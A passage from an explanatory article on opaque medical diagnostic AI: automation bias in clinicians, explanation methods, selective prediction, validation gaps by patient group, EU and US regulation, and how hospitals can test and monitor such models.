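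In a second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named the skin disease in a photograph. Xu and colleagues report that the physicians resisted the AI's errors and benefited whether or not it was right. But the task was hard. Without AI, their first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. AI assistance raised that figure by an average of 21.5 points across the four conditions. The prediction alone helped most, with an estimated gain of about 26 points, so adding explanations brought no further benefit.

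The AI in these experiments was not biased. The researchers had trained the melanoma network with conditional adversarial training to make it about equally accurate on light and dark skin. When lay people had its help, the gap in their accuracy between skin tones fell from 3.3 to 1.7 points. This suggests that a fair model can reduce people's own disparities, but the experiments didn't test whether people would notice an unfair one.

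Clinicians' opinions are a poor guide to which explanations work. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 people, most of them physicians and 15% medical students. Although 88% of participants agreed that an AI should explain its diagnosis, participants trusted half of the false diagnoses they were shown. They gave the highest ratings to a box on the image combined with a written report, but even this led to 32% false and 20% partly false diagnoses. Heat maps led to the most false diagnoses. But each kind of explanation came with only one correct and one incorrect case, so an unusually hard image could account for its rank.

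### Designs that discourage deference

One way to reduce automation bias is to make clinicians record their own judgement before they see the AI's. In the dermatology experiments, when the AI's prediction was wrong, both lay people and physicians did worse if they saw it before making their own judgement. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred especially strongly when a language model's explanation came first.

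Clinicians who make their own assessment before seeing the AI's can still be misled by it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists worked in this order. AI improved their overall performance, but the rate of automation bias, in which wrong advice overturned a correct assessment, was 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it appeared to make the consequences worse.

Kraft and colleagues asked eight sleep specialists to mark brief disruptions of sleep in overnight recordings, with AI help either from the start or only as a check after their own scoring. The help was either opaque or transparent, and the transparent version showed the AI's confidence, its decision threshold and the signals that had influenced it. When the specialists used the AI as a final check, transparent help improved their performance by a median of about 30% over opaque help. But transparency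 and checking afterwards both slowed the work, and most of the specialists preferred help from the start. The result may also make the AI look more useful than it is, because the researchers judged performance against the same clinical standard that they had used to train it.

Other interfaces make the user pause, for instance by delaying the AI's advice by 30 seconds. This is called cognitive forcing. Kraft and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues in which users often followed wrong suggestions unless the interface prompted them to think first.

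A further option is to hide predictions that are likely to be wrong, which is called selective prediction. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested it on 259 clinicians with new cases of respiratory failure. In place of a hidden prediction, clinicians read that the model was deferring to them. The results below cover the predictions that the system picked out as potentially harmful:

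| Condition | Treatment accuracy | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Those predictions hidden | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions stopped the overtreatment but not the undertreatment. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the disease was absent, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it was not. In an exploratory comparison, clinicians who had used clinical decision support before recovered all of their lost accuracy, while the rest recovered only 3 of 12 points.

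A real system would probably do worse. Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, and deliberately hid a few correct ones too. A hospital wouldn't have the true diagnoses in advance, and a network that relies on a shortcut can assign high confidence to wrong predictions, so clinicians might still see the biased ones.

### How to set up a test

To test whether explanations protect patients from a biased model, a hospital or developer needs cases where the model is wrong for one patient group and cases where it is right for that group. Without the second kind, clinicians could score well by rejecting every prediction about those patients. The test needs at least three conditions: no AI, predictions alone, and predictions with explanations. Randomly assigning clinicians to conditions and using the same cases in each keeps differences between clinicians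 or patients from distorting the comparison.

Trials should test biases that make a model miss illness as well as those that cause false alarms. All three biases in the Michigan trial made the model overdiagnose, and clinicians saw a heat map only when the score was above 50. If a model with this rule wrongly gave a group of sick patients low scores, as some chest X-ray networks do, clinicians would see no heat map for those patients.

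The main outcome should be how often clinicians correctly overrule the model. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, use measures developed by Schemmer and colleagues, which require a first judgement, then the AI's advice, then a final answer:

correct overruling = correct first answers kept despite wrong advice / all correct first answers that met wrong advice

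correct acceptance = wrong first answers changed after correct advice / all wrong first answers that met correct advice

If the first answer already agrees with the advice, the case counts towards neither measure, because nobody can tell whether the advice had any influence. Suppose a test gives these results for one patient group:

| | Predictions alone | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first answers kept despite wrong advice | 120 of 200 (60%) | 130 of 200 (65%) |
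| Wrong first answers changed after correct advice | 100 of 200 (50%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |

Final accuracy rises from 55% to 67.5%, mostly because clinicians accept correct advice more often. The rate at which they overrule wrong advice rises by 5 points, with a 95% interval of about −5 to +15 points even if every answer is independent. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of this size, the test would need nearly 1,500 answers to cases with wrong advice in each condition, and more if each clinician contributes several.

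Asking clinicians for a first answer also affects the test, because judging a case before seeing the AI's output can make them defer to it less. If clinicians will see the output immediately in practice, some should see it immediately in the test, and the researchers can compare their final answers with those of clinicians who had no AI.

That comparison also keeps researchers from blaming the AI for mistakes doctors would have made anyway. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors who saw a wrong suggestion gave a matching wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). Doctors who could not see the suggestion made the matching error in 19 of 47 (40%), and the difference was not significant.

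Reported trust cannot replace these measures. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants gave wrong recommendations lower trust ratings on average but still accepted half of them.

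## Deciding whether an opaque model may be used on patients

A hospital can measure a network's errors by patient group and test the network with clinicians, and still not know why it called a particular patient healthy. Whether that should stop the hospital from using the network depends on what the explanation would be for. Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people usually want an interpretable model as a means to an end, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and that they can sometimes achieve that end without one.

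Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring take three problems from Krishnan's paper. If clinicians can't follow a model's reasoning, they may not be justified in accepting its output, may be unable to tell whether bias has affected that output, and may have no rational way to resolve a disagreement with the model. Evidence that a model is reliable solves some of these problems better than others.

### Justifying a decision

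A doctor can reasonably rely on a blood test without knowing its chemistry if she knows how often it is wrong. A network's error rates can justify relying on it in the same way, and explaining its arithmetic might add little. Pedeferri (2021), summarising Krishnan's paper, compares this to explaining why someone gave an answer by describing how their neurons fired.

The error rates a clinician uses have to come from patients like the one she is treating. In the earlier test set of 1,000 patients, the network did not flag 738 patients in group A, of whom 9 (1.2%) were ill, and 85 in group B, of whom 4 (4.7%) were ill. A clinician who relied on the overall rate of 1.6% would be too confident in a negative result for a patient from group B.

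Reliability is also not enough when the model's goal is in question. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives the example of a model that allocates donor organs. Describing how the model reached its allocation would not settle whether the allocation is fair, because that is a moral question. The risk score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied raised the same problem, because the cost of care was a poor basis for choosing who got extra help.

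### Detecting discrimination

An auditor can compare error rates between groups without an explanation of any prediction.

An explanation can even point to the wrong attribute. Rudin illustrates this with COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a simple model could use race to reproduce scores that COMPAS had calculated from age and criminal history alone. Conversely, an explanation might attribute a prediction to age when the network had used race.

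Rudin's objection is about what information COMPAS uses, so it would not justify unequal error rates. A developer who wants to fix a gap in error rates needs to know its cause, but she can use targeted tests to look for it. If nobody recorded which group each person belongs to, neither error rates nor explanations are likely to reveal the discrimination.

### Settling a disagreement

Suppose a doctor is right about 80% of patients and a network about 90%, that each gives a yes-or-no answer, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree about a patient:

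odds that the network is right = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.8) = 2.25

That is a probability of about 69%, so the doctor should usually accept the network's answer. If the network is right about only 70% of patients in one group, the odds fall to (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.8) = 0.58, a probability of about 37%. For those patients, she should usually keep to her own view.

These figures give the doctor a starting point, but she may have information that the network did not use. Rudin points out that it is hard to judge how much outside information should raise or lower an opaque score. COMPAS scores, for example, don't take into account the seriousness of the current crime, and many judges may not know this. A doctor with a list of the network's inputs could see that the patient's blood results were not among them, but she still would not know how much those results should change the score, or whether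 the network had already extracted the same information from the image.

An explanation would be most valuable here, because it could show that this prediction depended on a scanner marker. Current methods can't do this reliably, and heat maps did not prevent most of the harm when clinicians used a deliberately biased model. Getting a second reader or a further test is often safer than relying on an explanation.

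### Whether an unfaithful explanation is worth having

Rudin argues that explanations of an opaque model must be wrong. If an explanation matched the model completely, nobody would need the model. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are. Rudin concludes that the user can then trust neither the explanation nor the model.

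This shows that any simpler explanation must differ from the network somewhere, but the difference may not matter for the question a doctor or auditor is asking. A gradient, for instance, leaves out nearly everything about a network but is still exact for tiny changes. Rudin's objection to heat maps is more practical. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same on one photograph of a dog, so they can't explain why the network chose one label over the other.

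Boris Babic and others applied similar criticism to medicine in *Beware explanations from AI* (*Science*, 2021). They cautioned against requiring explanations of opaque models in health care, because this currently means using post hoc methods. A passage quoted in *The AI/ML Wars* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, calls the apparent advantage of such methods "fool's gold", because the reasons they give may not be the actual reasons for a prediction.

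Babic and colleagues add a geometrical reason in their 2026 article. LIME, a popular method, explains a prediction by fitting a linear model close to one patient, but a straight line that matches a curve near one point can't follow it everywhere. Suppose a model's risk score depends on body temperature t as (t − 37)². For a patient at 39°C, the explanation is that each extra degree raises the score by about 4, while for a patient at 35°C, each extra degree lowers it by about 4. Both explanations are correct for small changes, but a doctor who has seen only the first would wrongly expect the model to give a very cold patient a low score.

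Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring accept that post hoc explanations are approximations and defend them anyway. They argue that human experts also give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement, and people still rely on those reasons. Scientists, too, learn from idealised models that are literally false. They also cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its inputs changed. A doctor who can do this has some practical understanding of the model, even if she knows nothing about its parameters.

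The evidence for this defence is mixed. The article cites a study by Eiband and colleagues in which explanations containing no information produced about as much reported trust as real ones. A footnote describes another difficulty, which is that a good reason may not be the real one. Its example is a manager who rejects a proposal for lack of money when he is really worried about his own position, and who would still reject it if money became available. Similarly, a heat map might mark a lung opacity when the network had responded to the scanner marker. The doctor would accept the reason, but the network would still flag the next bedside patient with clear lungs.

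Even an unfaithful explanation can suggest what to test, and an auditor can check the suggestion by changing the input. A doctor at the bedside usually can't run that check, so she has less reason to rely on the explanation.

### The comparison with drugs

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine already relies on treatments that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. London would test medical AI the way doctors test other treatments, preferably in randomised trials. In a passage quoted by Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, he calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless there is evidence of benefits that make up for the lost accuracy.

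*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) likewise puts thorough validation ahead of explanations. Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust an unexplained model if it is reliable and its use is justifiable. They note that patients trust paracetamol because of the trials and institutions behind it.

Babic and colleagues also argue that understanding a model is not enough to make people trust it. They imagine a simple, otherwise fair formula for allocating organs that lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. People who understood the formula would indeed trust it less, but the example also supports transparency. Anyone who read the formula would see the flaw at once, whereas an auditor of an opaque version would find it only if somebody had recorded what patients drive.

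Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard accept that the comparison with drugs is enough to rule out a complete ban on opaque models, but argue that doctors may still have good reason to prefer readable ones. Accurate predictions improve health only if doctors use them well, and doctors may ignore a model they do not understand. A readable model could therefore help patients more even if it is less accurate. Choosing a readable model often sacrifices little accuracy on tabular records, though it can sacrifice more on images. Experiments are needed to find out whether doctors do use readable models better, which is another reason to run the trials London wants, where clinicians use the model and the outcome measured is patients' health.

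Grote's stronger objection is that one good trial of a network may not be enough for the next hospital. If a drug trial includes all the relevant groups, researchers often expect its results to hold elsewhere, because the drug acts on biology that patients largely share. A network's performance also depends on cameras, lighting and how staff label the data, so it can fail at another hospital in the same city. Grote cites a study by Beede and colleagues of a network for diabetic eye disease that had outperformed specialists during development. At a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many images that the network couldn't grade. London's standard therefore requires more of a network than of a drug.

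### Patients missing from the validation data

The appeal to validation is weakest for patients whom the validation study left out or barely included. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, give a formula for how badly a model could perform in one group without changing its average. If S is the overall sensitivity and x is the group's share of the patients, the worst case is that every missed patient belongs to the group:

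lowest possible sensitivity in the group = 1 − (1 − S) / x

Across 27 studies of Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a commercial chest X-ray product, the average sensitivity was 84%, and women made up about 47% of patients. If every ill patient it missed were a woman, its sensitivity for women could be as low as 1 − 0.16 / 0.47, or 66%. For a group that makes up 14% of patients, an overall sensitivity of 86% or less is compatible with the model missing every ill patient in the group. These figures are lower limits, not estimates, and strictly the calculation should use the group's share of ill patients rather than of all patients. If a group is absent from the data, the average provides no information about the model's sensitivity for that group.

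Drug trials also leave people out, but doctors can sometimes use what they know of a drug's mechanism to judge whether it is likely to work in a pregnant woman or a child. With an opaque network, they have no mechanism to reason from. A doctor reading an additive model could notice that a fast heartbeat raises its risk score, remember that pregnancy raises the heart rate, and distrust the score for a pregnant patient. Opacity therefore does the most harm where validation data are missing, and the comparison with aspirin gives little support for using an opaque model in those cases.

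### How little evidence authorised devices have

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to registered prospective trials. Twelve had results posted in the trial registry, and three (0.2%) had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. The FDA's list has since grown, and Youn counted 1,430 devices with decisions up to the end of December 2025.

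The count of 34 may be slightly too high, because the paper's breakdown classes four of the trials as retrospective. But it probably leaves out more trials than it wrongly includes. The researchers took trial numbers from the summaries that the FDA publishes when it clears a device, so they could easily miss a trial that began later. The true number is therefore likely to be higher, but it would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion. The researchers also had no comparison with devices that don't use AI.

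The law is part of the reason there are so few trials. Most AI devices reach the American market through a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that a product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. This route does not require a new prospective trial, and the older product may not have had one either.

The trials also left out many patients. Pregnant women were ineligible for 42% of the heart trials, and children for nearly all the trials. Nine of the 34 reported results by subgroup, and only three by race or ethnicity. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that manufacturers run a prospective study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance and a trial of at least 2,000 afterwards. These minimums would be too low for small groups. If 10% of patients belong to a group and 10% of that group is ill, a study of 500 would include about five ill patients from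 the group, and a trial of 2,000 about 20. It would be better to require a minimum number of ill patients in each group.

Published studies of commercial products have similar gaps. Walston and colleagues reviewed 545 studies that validated 252 radiology products. Only 77 of the studies (14%) reported both how many patients were in each demographic group and how well the model performed in each group.

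| Attribute | Studies giving the number of patients in each group | Of these, studies also giving performance in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 366 | 59 |
| Age | 79 | 40 |
| Race or ethnicity | 45 | 8 |

Newer studies were not significantly more likely to report performance by group. Manufacturer funding made no detectable difference either, although the confidence interval was wide enough that it could have halved or nearly doubled the odds. More than half of the products (135) had only one study. Researchers could in principle measure bias by combining studies, but Walston and colleagues estimate that 14 of 21 tuberculosis datasets contain too few patients even to compare men and women.

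The gap also exists in Japan, where *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no results by age, sex or ethnicity for any of the products it examined. It found reported differences between scanner manufacturers for three of them. One lung nodule detector had a sensitivity of 65% on GE machines and 69% on Canon machines.

The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 AI devices, 60 of which were associated with recalls, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Somebody has to notice a fault before a device is recalled, so we can learn little from these figures about errors that affect only one patient group.

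### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act does not ban opaque models, but it sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including AI medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. Most diagnostic software falls into this class.

| Subject | Main duty | Start for medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality (Article 10) | The developer must use relevant and sufficiently representative data and examine them for bias. | August 2, 2028 |
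| Transparency (Article 13) | Users must be able to interpret the output. Instructions must state the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups. | August 2, 2028 |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | People must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias and override the output. | August 2, 2028 |
| Explanation (Article 86) | A person affected by certain decisions can ask what part the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. | Covers only uses that the Act lists separately |

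The dates come from the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). It postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists by name, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, including medical devices. Emergency triage of patients is a listed use, so a hospital buying triage software should ask the manufacturer which date it is working to. Until then, manufacturers still have to follow the EU's existing medical device law, which requires a clinical evaluation and surveillance after sale.

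The right to an explanation is narrow. It can apply to a patient whom a triage system gave low priority, but probably not to one whose tumour an ordinary diagnostic network missed. It covers the decision and the AI's part in it, so a hospital might comply without producing a heat map. Babic and colleagues note that some scholars find a broader right in the EU's data protection law. But that law's rules on automated decisions apply only when no person is meaningfully involved, so they often do not cover a diagnosis made by a doctor.

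Support for human oversight is stronger than the evidence that it works. Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, held six workshops at Geneva University Hospitals with clinicians, patients, students and other staff. Participants identified human review of automated decisions as the most critical transparency measure, with 84% supporting it. But the paper also cites research in which training doctors about AI did not eliminate automation bias, and a study in which endoscopists who routinely used AI became worse at finding abnormalities without it. A hospital could therefore formally meet the oversight duty with reviewers who rarely catch the model's mistakes.

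### What American rules require

In the United States, opacity affects whether software needs FDA review. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so a chest X-ray network needs authorisation whether or not anyone can explain it. The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026, but guidance can't remove a condition set by statute.

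For software that does need authorisation, draft FDA guidance from January 2025 recommends that manufacturers test performance in demographic subgroups and plan how to monitor performance after sale. Unlike a regulation, guidance doesn't bind manufacturers. A manufacturer can also agree with the FDA in advance on a plan for updating a model, and updates within that plan need no new application. A hospital may therefore be using a different version from the one in the published study.

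Since January 2025, a US federal rule has required certified health record software that supplies a predictive model to give users details about the model, including its training data, its validation and any measures of fairness. In December 2025, the health department proposed dropping these requirements, so a hospital should check the rule's current text and require the same disclosures in its purchase contract.

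A rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits hospitals and insurers that receive federal money from discriminating through decision-support tools. Since May 2025, they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or certain other attributes as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. In October 2025, a federal court struck down the wider regulation's provisions on gender identity but left this duty in place.

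The duty to identify tools has a serious weakness because it depends on their inputs. A hospital that searched its software for race variables would miss both the cost-based risk score, which did not use race as an input, and a network that receives only an X-ray. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to both tools, and measuring errors by group would cover them too.

### What a hospital should keep on file

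A hospital can ask for most of the information it needs before it signs a contract. Physics World's *AI algorithms in radiology* reports a recommendation that vendors state their decision thresholds, because changing the threshold can change the bias. It also notes that no single fairness measure suits every case, so the hospital should record which one it chose and why.

| Record | What it should contain |
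|---|---|
| Intended use | The patients, the decision, the inputs, the model's version and the threshold |
| Validation by group | Numbers of ill and healthy patients, sensitivity, false positive rate and calibration, each with its interval |
| Gaps | Groups with no data or too few ill patients for a useful estimate |
| Local test | The same measures on the hospital's own patients and scanners |
| Known shortcuts | Which markers, scanners and demographic attributes somebody has tested, and how |
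| Use by clinicians | How often they correctly overrule the model, with results by patient group |
| Responsibility | Who reviews the figures and who can switch the model off |

The hospital should decide what to do about any gaps it records. If a model has no validation data for pregnant women, the hospital can choose not to use it on them. It can also run the model silently, recording the predictions without showing them to anyone, until there are enough ill patients to estimate the model's performance. Silent use exposes no patient to the model's errors, but collecting enough cases may take years for a small group.

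Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring recommend adding what other philosophers call an institutional explanation. It describes how the developers designed the system, what they did to avoid bias and why anyone should trust them. The explanation gives doctors useful background, but it comes largely from the seller and can't replace the local test.

### What to monitor by patient group

Monitoring can miss the errors that matter most. Suppose a hospital X-rays 200 patients from group B each month, and 20 of them are ill. The network flags 12 of the ill patients and 18 of the healthy ones. If staff follow up only the 30 flagged patients, they will confirm 12 cases and may never learn of the eight that the network missed. If a radiologist also reads 100 films chosen at random from the 170 unflagged ones, she can expect to find about five of the missed cases.

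At this rate, the hospital would need more than four months to collect the 90 or so ill patients needed for a reasonable estimate of sensitivity. The share of patients flagged gives an earlier warning because it requires no diagnosis. If the network normally flags 30 of the 200, chance alone would push the monthly count below 20 only about once in 50 months. A fall of that size could mean that a software update or a new scanner had lowered the group's scores, or that fewer patients were ill, so the hospital should treat it as a reason to reread films. With ten groups monitored, a false alarm would occur about every five months, so staff need to plan time for the checks.

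The hospital should also track how often doctors overrule the model in each group. A falling rate could mean that the model has improved or that doctors have stopped checking it, and rereading unflagged films helps to tell which. The hospital should test the model locally again after any change of scanner, threshold or model version, because the earlier results apply to the old setup. If missed illness in one group exceeds a limit the hospital set beforehand, the person responsible should suspend the model for that group while staff look for the cause.
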